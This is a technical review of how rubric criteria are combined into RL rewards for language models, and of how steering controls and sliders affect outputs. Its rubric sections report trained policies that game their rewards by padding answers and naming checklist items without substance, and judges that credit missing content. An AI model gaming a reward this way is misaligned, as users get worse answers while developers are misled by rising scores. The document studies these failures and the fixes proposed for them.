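*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested more precise feedback with a method called Fine-Grained RLHF. People marked the faulty passages in long answers to factual questions, and the researchers trained three reward models on these labels. One scored short stretches of text for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, another scored each sentence for factual errors, and the third scored the whole answer for missing information. PPO used a weighted sum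 of the scores but applied each score to the part of the text it rated. Human raters found fewer factual errors in the resulting answers than in those of a policy trained on overall preferences.

Rubric rewards usually lose this information about location because GRPO gives every word of an answer the same credit or blame. Adding up the verdicts also affects which improvements the policy learns.

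### Why a sum favors easy criteria

Suppose a rubric for the Python function has three equally weighted criteria. The policy passes the existing tests with probability 0.9, explains the change with probability 0.9, and makes the function run much faster on large inputs with probability 0.2. If the reward is the weighted sum of the criteria, the expected reward is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2) / 3, or about 0.67. If the answer earns a reward only when all three criteria hold, and they hold independently, the expected reward is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.162.

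The table shows how much the expected reward rises when one probability goes up by 0.1:

| Improvement | Sum | All three must hold |
|---|---|---|
| An easy criterion, from 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.033 | 0.018 |
| The hard criterion, from 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.033 | 0.081 |

When the criteria are summed, making the explanation more reliable raises the reward as much as making the speed-up more reliable, and it is probably much easier to learn. If the reward requires all three criteria to hold, improving the speed-up raises it 4.5 times as much as improving the explanation. The gain from improving one criterion is then proportional to the probability that all the others hold, so the reward rises most when the model fixes the failure that most often spoils an otherwise good answer.

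When criteria are added into one reward, high scores on easy criteria can compensate for a low score on a hard one. Over thousands of updates, the policy can therefore learn to satisfy the easy criteria without improving on the hard one.

### Higher coverage, worse medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this on medical questions and proposes a method called ProRubric. Before training, a language model sorts the criteria in each prompt's checklist, usually 20 to 30, into two to five groups. It rewrites each group as one description and adds a failure clause naming something that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care. The judge then gives one yes/no verdict per group. Each group's weight is the total weight of its criteria, and the reward is the weighted average of the verdicts.

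One prompt comes from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric sorts the prompt's 32 criteria into four groups, which cover recognizing an emergency, explaining possible causes, describing the tests to expect and communicating clearly. The emergency group has 59 of the 233 points, so an answer can fail to send the person to urgent care and still earn about 75% of the reward. ProRubric limits how much meeting some criteria can make up for missing others in the same group, but it still allows this between groups.

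In the six-item bereavement rubric, a designer could likewise group the day of the death with the ban on invented medical details, since an error in either would misinform the manager. The warm reply, which invents a long illness, would then lose credit for both items, and its score would fall from 0.74 to 0.52. The formal reply would still score 0.85.

The main experiment used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on different rewards, with three runs for each. The paper reports two scores on HealthBench, the medical test written by physicians. *Coverage* is the score on criteria written for the particular conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on and training never used, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

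| Reward during training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Criteria summed | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| ProRubric, two to five groups | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Same groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One rating for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Criteria summed, length limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
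| Criteria summed, important ones reweighted | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |

Compared with the untrained model (the model before rubric training), summing the criteria raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. A developer who checked only coverage would have concluded that the model had improved.

For example, one user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The policy trained on the sum replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for that prompt, one of which is not to bury an emergency referral in a wordy answer. The ProRubric policy replied with 5,277 characters and passed both.

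ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost in training on the sum, without reducing coverage, but the model still ended well below its starting point. In a repeat of the training, appropriateness under the sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and ended at 23.8 after 300. With ProRubric it fell more slowly, to 50.3 at step 50 and 35.3 at the end.

### Which changes made a difference

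Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 points, which is good evidence that aggregation caused part of the loss. Giving the whole checklist a single rating did about as well as ProRubric and needs no groups. This method, called implicit aggregation, also gave Gunjal and colleagues their best results.

The all-or-nothing rule may not matter much. When the judge gave each group one of four levels of credit instead of pass or fail, appropriateness was 36.3, within the variation between training runs. In all the successful versions, no single criterion is rewarded separately.

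A designer also has to choose how many verdicts to add into the reward. A judge can read 30 criteria while the reward adds up only four verdicts, so a team can write a detailed rubric without letting every item make up for every other.

The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no weight to duplicates and formatting, and subtracted points for unnecessary tests, but appropriateness stayed about the same as with the ordinary sum.

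Halving the length limit also had little effect, although it made the answers 42% shorter. Length can't be the only cause, because ProRubric's answers were longer than these and still more appropriate. But even the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test doesn't show how much a stricter limit would help.

When the criteria were summed into one reward, a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but coverage was only 28.4, so the policy had learned little. ProRubric worked better with a moderate penalty, scoring 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage.

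The highest appropriateness score, 66.3, came from training the model to imitate a published set of answers, each rated the best of six using a rubric. This method also improved coverage, and it didn't maximize a rubric reward during training. Rubrics may therefore be safer for selecting good answers than for repeatedly training a policy to raise its scores. However, imitation lowered accuracy on a medical exam by 5.7 points, while ProRubric left it almost unchanged.

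The researchers also tested the rewards before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts. The table gives the average change in reward on a 100-point scale:

| Edit | Criteria summed | Same groups, original wording | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
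| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

When the criteria were summed, an answer gained far more reward for merely mentioning a relevant item than it lost for omitting the key advice. Grouping the criteria removed most of the reward for mentions. Yet even ProRubric deducted only 2.2 points when the key advice was deleted, perhaps because many of the untrained answers already failed the relevant group and had little reward to lose. A developer can run this kind of test cheaply and fix the rubric before paying for training.

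### Tasks where adding up criteria works better

The effect of summing criteria varied by domain. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trained policies for science, dialogue and writing, then scored them on four general criteria, such as adapting to the user and including only useful material. Compared with the untrained model, training on the summed criteria lowered this score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing.

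The result shows that a sum need not make answers worse, but ProRubric raised the writing score even more, by 24.3 points, so a sum isn't necessarily the best choice for writing. The paper doesn't establish why a sum didn't make answers worse, but suggests that a writing policy may work new material into the text instead of adding it at the end.

In science, grouping the original criteria recovered little, while ProRubric's rewritten descriptions recovered 7.5 points, so grouping alone isn't a general fix. Many of the science criteria require a derivation, and a policy can't satisfy those by mentioning a term.

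On ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions, the policy trained on summed criteria scored slightly higher than the ProRubric policy (62.9 versus 61.1), and the order was the same with a larger model. The test rewards answers for covering many findings or methods, and ProRubric's answers sometimes left out less common ones. A sum suits this kind of task because each extra item is useful even if another is missing, whereas good background facts don't make up for a missing emergency referral.

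### How much depends on the AI judge

The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced the main scores for both coverage and appropriateness. On HealthBench answers that physicians had graded, its agreement with them was 0.62 in balanced F1, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. On the criteria about complex responses, its agreement was only 0.45, compared with 0.57 for the physicians.

Other judges agreed that the sum had lowered appropriateness but not on how much:

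| Judge | Untrained | Criteria summed | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 | 36.8 |
| Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 | 75.9 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 | 20.3 |

With Doubao-lite as the judge, the loss was only 8.2 points, but Doubao-lite is from the same model family as the training judge. A team that evaluates a policy with a model closely related to its training judge may therefore underestimate the damage. With GPT-5.6-luna as the judge, grouping the criteria without rewriting them scored 22.4, slightly above ProRubric, so rewriting the medical criteria is less clearly beneficial than grouping them.

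The judges also gave conflicting results on whether ProRubric had improved the model overall. They compared the trained model's medical answers with the untrained model's without a rubric. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated the trained model's answers better in about two-thirds of comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna rated the untrained model's better in 80%. The paper has no new human comparison that could settle this.

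### When an all-or-nothing reward teaches nothing

Putting the whole checklist into one group, so that all the criteria must hold together, might reduce compensation, but most answers would then get the same score, leaving GRPO nothing to learn from. This problem is called *reward sparsity*, a shortage of differences in reward between answers.

If an answer passes with probability q, the probability that all n answers in a group get the same verdict is

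qⁿ + (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose a checklist has 27 criteria and the policy meets each with probability 0.9, independently of the others. An answer then meets all 27 with probability 5.8%, and in 62% of groups of eight answers, none does. If the reward is the number of criteria met, the eight answers will almost never all get the same score.

The actual result was similar. When the researchers merged each medical checklist into one all-or-nothing description, 63% to 66% of groups had the same reward for every answer. Those groups took as much compute to generate and judge as any others but gave GRPO no way to rank their answers.

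Even so, the policy reached 36.9 for appropriateness, about the same as ProRubric. Its coverage was lower, at 33.5 instead of 35.0, but scores varied by about that much between runs. A third of the groups evidently provided enough signal for this model and these prompts. The loss could be much greater on harder prompts, where correct answers are rarer. If the policy met each of three criteria with probability 0.2, raising one of those probabilities to 0.3 would increase an all-or-nothing reward by only 0.004, compared with 0.033 for a sum.

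Dividing the criteria into a few groups is a compromise between these problems. Within each group, easy items can't make up for a serious failure on the same matter, and the policy can still earn some reward for the parts it gets right.

### Missing criteria, aggregation or judge errors

Researchers disagree about why a higher rubric score can come with a worse answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes what rubrics leave out. Reward hacking means raising the reward without achieving what the developers wanted. The paper's rubrics came from the RubricHub collection, which also supplied the medical rubrics for ProRubric.

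A language model classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, had 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that check whether claims are true or that forbid something had 8.6%. Listing facts that a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or waste the reader's time.

During medical training, the policy went from satisfying 27.6% of the criteria on what to include to satisfying 42.5%, while its score on truth and on what to avoid fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Three leading AI models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by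 2.91.

The strong judge used in training agreed with the leading models on about 92% of criteria, so judge errors probably don't explain the whole reversal. It is less clear whether the missing criteria caused it. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't vary the balance of criteria or the aggregation rule, and they call this evidence correlational. They also trained only one policy for each set-up.

The ProRubric experiments are stronger evidence about cause because they change how the criteria are combined but keep the criteria fixed. However, grouping the criteria in their original wording recovered only about a third of the lost appropriateness, so other causes may explain the rest.

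An additional experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* supports both explanations. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, which asked the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking:

| Aggregation | Appropriateness without the new criterion | Appropriateness with it |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria summed | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

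When the criteria were summed, the new criterion recovered 8.2 points, nearly as many as grouping the criteria as originally worded. Combining the new criterion with ProRubric recovered 17.1 points. Missing criteria and aggregation therefore each seem to matter even when the other is fixed.

The new criterion had an advantage, though, because it describes almost exactly what the appropriateness test measures and makes up between a sixth and a third of the rubric's total weight, far more than one item out of 30 normally would. ProRubric isn't a pure test of aggregation either, because its failure clauses add things to avoid. Removing most of those clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points.

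Judges can also give credit for content that isn't there. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) started with 1,000 answers that had passed a criterion, then asked GPT-5.5 to delete everything needed to satisfy it. GPT-4o-mini still passed 82.0% of the edited answers, and GPT-5.4-mini passed 69.8%. When the edit removed only generic statements, they passed 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. The judges passed fewer answers when the required content was deleted, but still far too many, assuming the edits removed all of it.

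Their remedy scores each criterion on whether the answer satisfies it, contains the required content and supports it with evidence, then uses the lowest of these scores, so an answer can't make up for missing content by sounding satisfactory. The full method, which also revises the rubric during training, raised scores on a difficult version of HealthBench by 2.46 to 3.19 points.

### Other ways to repair a summed reward

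**Prerequisites.** Some criteria deserve credit only if another one holds. An explanation of why the Python function is faster has little value if the function isn't faster. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, represent such relations as a graph and discount a criterion when its prerequisite fails. With one prerequisite, the adjusted score is

q_i = p_i × (q_j + (1 − q_j)λ)

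where p_i is the judge's score for the criterion, q_j is the adjusted score for its prerequisite and λ is the share of credit that remains if the prerequisite fails. For a strong prerequisite, λ is 0.2. If the explanation scores 0.9 but the speed-up scores only 0.1, the explanation's adjusted score is about 0.25.

On 500 HealthBench conversations, a policy trained with these soft discounts scored 62.9, compared with 56.7 for one trained with an ordinary sum. A policy trained with all credit removed when a prerequisite failed scored 54.6. People preferred the soft-discount policy's answers to those of the policy trained with a sum in 72.9% of comparisons, excluding ties.

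Lv and colleagues think the strict rule did badly because judges make mistakes, and one wrong verdict erases valid credit for other criteria. If a judge wrongly fails one in ten satisfied criteria and a program requires five separate passes, a fully correct answer would pass only 59% of the time. ProRubric's judge gives one verdict for a whole group, so its errors don't multiply like this, which may be why strict groups did no harm there.

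*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) omits a random selection of criteria at each training step. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. A policy that learns to open every answer with a tidy list then won't earn a reward for good organization at every step.

Qwen3-8B was trained on science questions using a weaker judge and evaluated by a stronger one. With all the criteria in the reward, the stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5 but averaged 50.4 late in training. Dropout, which left out about half of the criteria, raised the late average to 57.4. In medicine, the improvement was smaller, from 28.2 to 30.1.

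Dropout doesn't stop compensation, because the average reward still favors the same answers. It mainly slows the decline after the peak. Stopping the ordinary science run at its best point would have helped more than continuing to train with dropout, although finding that point requires checking regularly with the stronger judge.

Dropout is less effective when criteria are near-duplicates. If the bereavement rubric has three items about sympathy and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues got better results by dropping similar criteria as a block. Giving more weight to criteria whose verdicts varied most within a group lowered the late medical score to 27.0, which was worse than making no change.

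*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness of summing rewards, which is that normalizing the total can discard how much better one answer is than another. Suppose GRPO compares two answers on two pass/fail rewards. If one answer fails both and the other passes one, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the better answer passes both, the advantages are the same, because GRPO divides by the spread of the totals. GDPO normalizes each reward separately before adding them, which doubles the advantages in the second case to −1.41 and 1.41.

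Normalizing each reward separately preserves more differences between answers, but the results are still added, so a high score on one criterion can offset a low score on another. Some ties also remain. If every answer passes exactly one of two equally weighted tests, each answer's normalized scores cancel, although the paper uses such a case as an example of a tie that GDPO resolves.

Liu and colleagues also found that giving a difficult goal a larger weight may not make a policy prioritize it when another goal is much easier. They recommend giving the easier reward only after the harder one reaches a threshold. For instance, a developer could give credit for a short answer only if it is correct. Their experiments combined only two or three rewards, such as accuracy and length, so it is uncertain how well either technique would work with 30 criteria.

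## What extra controls add to steering precision

The model may not respond as intended when a user turns up a setting, just as it may not when a developer raises a weight during training. *Steering precision* has three measurable parts. The answer should reach the requested level. It should change in proportion to the setting, so that two steps have about twice the effect of one. The qualities that the user left alone should stay the same.

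*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) quantifies these for a rewriting task. It scores a text from 0 to 1 on several qualities and treats the scores as the coordinates of a point. Suppose a draft scores 0.3 for reading difficulty and 0.4 for formality. A user asks for a difficulty of 0.7 and no change in formality, and the model's rewrite scores 0.6 for difficulty and 0.7 for formality.

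The *steering error* is the distance between the requested point and the actual one, √(0.1² + 0.3²), or 0.32. *Miscalibration* is the miss along the requested direction divided by the requested change, 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25. *Orthogonality* is the sideways movement divided by the total movement, 0.3 / 0.42, or 0.71. Zero is best for all three measures.

### How weights steer a finished policy

Changing the reward weights after training doesn't change the policy, so the developer has to prepare it for different weights in advance. One way is to condition the policy on the weights by stating a set of them in each training prompt and using the same set in the reward. The policy then learns to connect the numbers with a way of answering. SteerLM does something similar with target labels.

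The other way is to train a separate copy of the starting model on each reward and mix the copies. If copy k has parameters θ_k, the steered model has parameters Σ w_k θ_k. Adams and colleagues mention one such method, rewarded soups, as a related approach. It needs only one training run per dimension, but it relies on averaged parameters producing a useful mixture of behaviours. Someone who weights warmth and brevity equally probably wants a short, kind letter, but mixing a warm model with a brief one might give a letter of middling length and warmth.

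### Most combinations of settings will be missing from training

Suppose the weights come in steps of 0.25 and add up to 1. A setting is then a way of dividing four quarters among K dimensions, and the number of settings is

K(K + 1)(K + 2)(K + 3) / 24

The last column below shows how many training answers each setting would get if a developer divided 21,362 answers, the size of HelpSteer2, evenly among all the settings.

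| Dimensions | Settings | Answers per setting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 1,424 |
| 5 | 70 | 305 |
| 10 | 715 | 30 |
| 20 | 8,855 | 2.4 |

This grid is also very coarse for a long list. At most four dimensions can have nonzero weight, so with 20 dimensions the grid doesn't include equal weights. Steps of 0.05 would include them, but there would be about 69 billion settings.

The number of possible targets grows faster than the number of possible weightings because targets don't have to add up to 1. Adams and colleagues count 3,125 possible targets for HelpSteer2's five attributes at five levels each, and 117,649 for six moral values at seven levels each. Their system chose answers more accurately when the target named fewer attributes. A simpler method that describes the target in the prompt did no better than chance when the target named all five HelpSteer2 attributes.

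A policy therefore has to interpolate, both by filling in levels between those it saw in training, such as moderate warmth after low and high warmth, and by combining settings it never saw together. With 20 dimensions, the policy has to learn only 20 effects if each dimension's effect doesn't depend on the other settings, but if dimensions interact, each of the 190 pairs may need its own examples.

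Ordinary data contain few examples of some combinations of qualities because those qualities are correlated. Developers can create some of these combinations deliberately. Wang and colleagues used SteerLM with randomly chosen labels to write some of the answers in HelpSteer2, which made the styles more varied. But random labels don't guarantee that the model can produce every combination, such as a very helpful answer that is mostly wrong.

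### One weight among 20 has little effect

Even with perfect interpolation, a weight may change very little. Suppose each of K dimensions has a variance of 1, every pair of dimensions correlates at ρ, and the weights add up to 1. The variance of the total score is then

ρ + (1 − ρ) Σ w_k²

With equal weights, Σ w_k² is 1/K. The covariance between the equally weighted total and any other total works out as ρ + (1 − ρ)/K, which is also the variance of the equally weighted total. The correlation between the two totals is therefore

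r = √[(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K) / (ρ + (1 − ρ) Σ w_k²)]

Now double one dimension's share, from 1/K to 2/K, and shrink the others equally to make room. The sum of the squared weights becomes 1/(K − 1). If ρ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to

r = √(1 − 1/K²)

The last column of the table assumes that scores are normally distributed. Under that assumption, two totals with correlation r rank two answers in opposite orders in a fraction arccos(r)/π of cases.

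| Dimensions | Correlation between the totals | Pairs of answers that change order |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.968 | 8.0% |
| 10 | 0.995 | 3.2% |
| 20 | 0.999 | 1.6% |

With 20 dimensions, a user who doubles warmth's share of the total weight would change the winner in about one in 63 comparisons. Raising warmth to half of the total weight, ten times its original share, would still change only about 13% of winners. Correlation between dimensions contributes to this, but so does the number of dimensions. When dimensions are uncorrelated, doubling one share changes 16.7% of winners with 4 dimensions but only 7.2% with 20.

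Psychologists have long known about this effect. Samuel Wilks (1938), in *Weighting Systems for Linear Functions of Correlated Variables When There Is No Dependent Variable*, showed that different positive weightings of many positively correlated variables give nearly the same totals. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan (1974), in *Linear Models in Decision Making*, found that formulas with random weights of the right sign predicted outcomes better on average than human judges did, and that equal weights did better still. Howard Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, argued that equal weights usually reduce accuracy only slightly. This is convenient for prediction because the exact weights hardly matter, but it also means that moving a slider has little effect.

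### When a weight has more effect

The calculation assumes that good qualities tend to occur together, but users often adjust a setting because two qualities conflict. If four dimensions correlate at −0.2 instead of 0.5, doubling one share changes the winner in 25% of comparisons instead of 8%.

It also assumes a fixed collection of answers. A policy in training can write new ones, and a small change in the reward weights can reverse what it learns to do. Suppose each extra sentence of sympathy in the bereavement message raises its warmth score by 0.3 and lowers its brevity score by 0.4. With 20 equal weights of 0.05, another sentence lowers the total by 0.005. If the weight of warmth doubles to 0.10 and the others shrink to about 0.047, the same sentence raises the total by 0.011. The first weighting trains the policy to cut such sentences and the second trains it to add them, although both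 rank an ordinary collection of answers almost identically. GRPO strengthens the effect because it divides by the spread of rewards, which can turn a tiny difference into a full-sized update.

How much dilution matters therefore depends on the steering method. Dilution applies directly to a system that only picks among finished answers, but it matters less for a policy trained under many different weights, if that policy can improve on the dimension in question.

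### Side effects in rewritten texts

Chang and colleagues tested models on 64 texts with 32 rewriting requests each. They used formulas to measure reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, so an AI judge's mistakes can't explain the results. Each request named three of the four qualities and used "slightly" or "much" for small and large changes.

The models included several generations of GPT and Llama, along with DeepSeek and Qwen models, none newer than 2025. For Llama-3.3-70B, the median steering error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing levels at random. Larger models came closer to the requested size of change. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

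Side effects improved much less. The lowest median orthogonality was 0.718, again for Llama-3.3-70B. At 0.707, a text has moved as far sideways as along the requested direction, so at least half of this model's rewrites moved further sideways than in the requested direction.

The measure is a little harsh because it counts any imbalance among the three requested qualities as sideways movement. If a user asks for equal changes in difficulty, formality and length and only length changes, most of that movement counts as sideways even though the fourth quality stayed the same. A narrower analysis gives a clearer result. When Llama-3.3-70B was asked to change reading difficulty but not formality, harder texts also tended to become more formal. Requests that fit this tendency, such as harder and more formal, had a median steering error of 0.404, compared with 0.535 for requests against it, such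 as harder but less formal.

Telling the model to leave everything else alone didn't solve the problem, and neither did more detailed instructions. Picking the best of several rewrites helped, but each time the number of rewrites doubled, the median error fell by at most 0.031.

Reinforcement learning helped more. Chang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on requests to change either reading difficulty or formality, using three different rewards. The table gives averages on new texts.

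| Model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Reward for low miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Reward for low orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Reward for low steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

The untrained model had few side effects partly because it copied the original text in 13.2% of cases, which leaves other qualities unchanged but without making the requested change. After training on the full steering error, the model stopped copying and its outputs came much closer to the target, with about the same orthogonality as before.

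Orthogonality rose to 0.366 when the reward measured only miscalibration in the quality the user wanted to change, but stayed at 0.160 when the reward measured the full steering error, which also includes the other quality. An extra dimension can therefore improve precision even if no user adjusts it, because the developer can penalize changes in it.

Chang and colleagues also report that training nearly closed the gap between requests that fit the usual correlation and requests that go against it, but this happened mainly because results got worse for the requests that fit. Their orthogonality score, where lower is better, rose from 0.216 to 0.322, while the score for requests that go against the correlation improved only from 0.330 to 0.317. The training also involved only two qualities, so it doesn't show that the same method would keep 19 others unchanged.

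### Making a single control proportional

A different technique, activation steering, adds a direction to the model's internal state while it generates text. Developers usually find the direction by averaging the internal state over examples that show a trait and subtracting the average over examples that don't. The slider is the strength of the addition.

*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports that traits rose steadily with steering strength, but the rise was not necessarily proportional. The analysis also left out settings that made the model's text much less predictable, a sign of incoherence. Some traits stop responding or reverse at certain strengths. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) steered a trait they call power, whose effect flattened out below a strength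 of about −0.6 and peaked near 0.5. Turning the slider from 0.5 to 1 would therefore have weakened the trait. They find the range over which each trait responds and rescale the slider to match.

*Persona Dosing* (2026) works out which steering strength produces a requested score. For each trait, the method generates three answers to each of ten questions at 13 strengths. It then fits a non-decreasing curve of score against strength and uses it to find the strengths for scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80. This took 1,170 answers for three traits. Eleven of the 12 targets were reachable. The exception was a score of 20 for hallucination, which the unsteered model already exceeded.

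Calibrating 20 controls separately this way would take 7,800 answers, which is feasible. Calibrating every pair at all 169 combinations of the 13 strengths would take about 963,000. In practice, a developer would have to calibrate controls one at a time and hope they don't interfere with each other.

### What happens when users set two controls

Controls often interfere with each other. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) asked three models for specific levels of a quality, from 0 to 4, and then added a second quality to the request. They paired qualities that people can easily tell apart: humor with persuasiveness, clarity with politeness, and formality with assertiveness. GPT-4.1 compared the answers. A rank correlation of 1 means that the answers came out in exactly the requested order. The table averages the published correlations over the six qualities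 and three writing tasks.

| Model | One quality requested | Second quality held at a fixed level |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.91 | 0.83 |

The size of the loss depended heavily on the model and the pair. In stories, adding a persuasiveness setting lowered Llama's control of humor from 0.81 to 0.36, but Qwen's only from 0.92 to 0.90. These figures probably overstate the models' control, since a rank correlation measures only order. If each step made an answer very slightly funnier, the correlation would still be perfect.

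Activation steering has the same problem. Ogasawara and colleagues wanted to make Llama 2 7B warmer but less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. The figures are the percentages of test questions on which the model preferred the sycophantic answer or the warm one.

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy only | 46.0 | 26.5 |
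| More warmth only | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, added together | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, after separating the directions | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Ogasawara and colleagues found that reducing sycophancy also removed more than half of the model's warmth, and that turning warmth up at the same time restored very little of it. The two directions overlap, so steering along one also moves the model along the other. The researchers therefore switched to coordinates in which each trait has its own axis before steering. This recovered 13 points of warmth, but the model was still less warm than it was without any steering. They suggest that warmth is inherently tied to sycophancy to some extent, in which case no change of coordinates can fully separate the two.

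More controls mean more pairs that can conflict. *ORBIT* (2026) points out that as the number of steering directions grows, at least two are increasingly likely to oppose each other. If each pair had an independent 2% chance of a serious conflict, four controls (six pairs) would have an 11% chance of at least one conflict, and twenty controls (190 pairs) would have a 98% chance. Stronger steering can add to the problem. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) studied models that write by filling in many words at once and found that using more internal features to make a text positive also changed its topic and style more.

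Average accuracy can hide these failures. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026) measures how often a text has both the requested sentiment and the requested topic, and reports lower performance than with single controls. A model that reached each of 20 settings 90% of the time, independently, would get all 20 right in only 12% of answers.

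### The same setting on different tasks

A control can also work well on one task and badly on another. When Labroo and colleagues asked Gemma only for different levels of clarity, the correlation was 0.92 for stories, 0.52 for arguments and 0.15 for turning structured data into text. A developer who tested the clarity setting only on stories would have missed this difference.

A setting that affects every task may affect each one differently. If asked to be more concise about the Python function, a model might drop the explanation and comments, squeeze a readable loop into one dense line, or switch to the shorter set conversion and lose the original order. If asked to be more concise about the bereavement message, it might cut the condolences and keep the request for time off. The same slider may therefore reduce readability or correctness in the first answer and warmth in the second.

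A task-specific control avoids the ambiguity. "Explain the change in one sentence" specifies what to shorten, and anybody can check whether the answer complies. But that instruction doesn't apply to the letter, so the user has to define brevity again there.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, make such controls quick to create by turning phrases in the user's prompt into sliders, switches and menus. For a slider such as "funny", the system calculates the difference in each next word's log probability with and without that phrase, then multiplies it by the slider's value. A value of 0 removes the phrase's effect, 1 leaves it unchanged, and 3 is the maximum because larger values added little.

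On a scale from 1 to 7, raising the setting by one point raised the AI judge's intensity rating by 0.61 points on average. When the researchers wrote the number into the prompt instead, the rating rose by 0.32. Going from 2 to 6 would therefore raise the rating by about 2.4 points, compared with 1.3 for the prompt and 4 for a perfectly proportional control. The judge agreed only moderately with people (kappa 0.41).

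Twelve people also used the system to reproduce target texts. Their texts met 3.61 of four requirements on average, compared with 3.31 for people using ordinary prompts with the same model. The gain is modest and the study is small, but it measures whether the controls help users get the text they want.

### Dimensions found within one domain

A system could have a set of dimensions for each domain, a middle ground between universal settings and controls for a single prompt. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) presents an automatic method for finding such dimensions. A language model gives reasons for choosing either option in pairs from one domain. It condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, then describes both ends of each dimension and the kind of person who would prefer each end. The model then compares options on every dimension. For each dimension, the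 system finds the direction in its numerical representation of the options that best matches those comparisons.

Each dimension is meant to describe a real trade-off between its two ends, which a dimension from incorrect to correct would not do. For moral dilemmas, for example, one dimension runs from public to private, and reasonable people could want either.

The system also shows its conclusions as text that people can edit. After somebody picks a film, it might display "You aren't into action intensity", and the person can change "aren't into" to "like" or "love". The correction then influences the estimated preferences.

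The researchers tested this with 450 people choosing between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 choosing between films. Each person made 20 choices, and the system predicted choices not used for fitting. Using the ten named dimensions instead of ten random directions made it 8.1 percentage points more accurate for dilemmas and 6.8 points more accurate for films. The named dimensions also predicted at least as well as the same number of principal components, so using readable labels did not reduce accuracy here.

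Editing had mixed effects. The table shows the further change in accuracy when people could correct three of the system's conclusions after each choice.

| Kind of edit | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove a conclusion | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Choose among five levels | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

In all four cases, people preferred the summary of their tastes that included their edits, even where the edits didn't make predictions more accurate. They may have preferred it just because they recognized their own corrections. So a user's statement that a control panel describes them well is not good evidence that its settings are precise.

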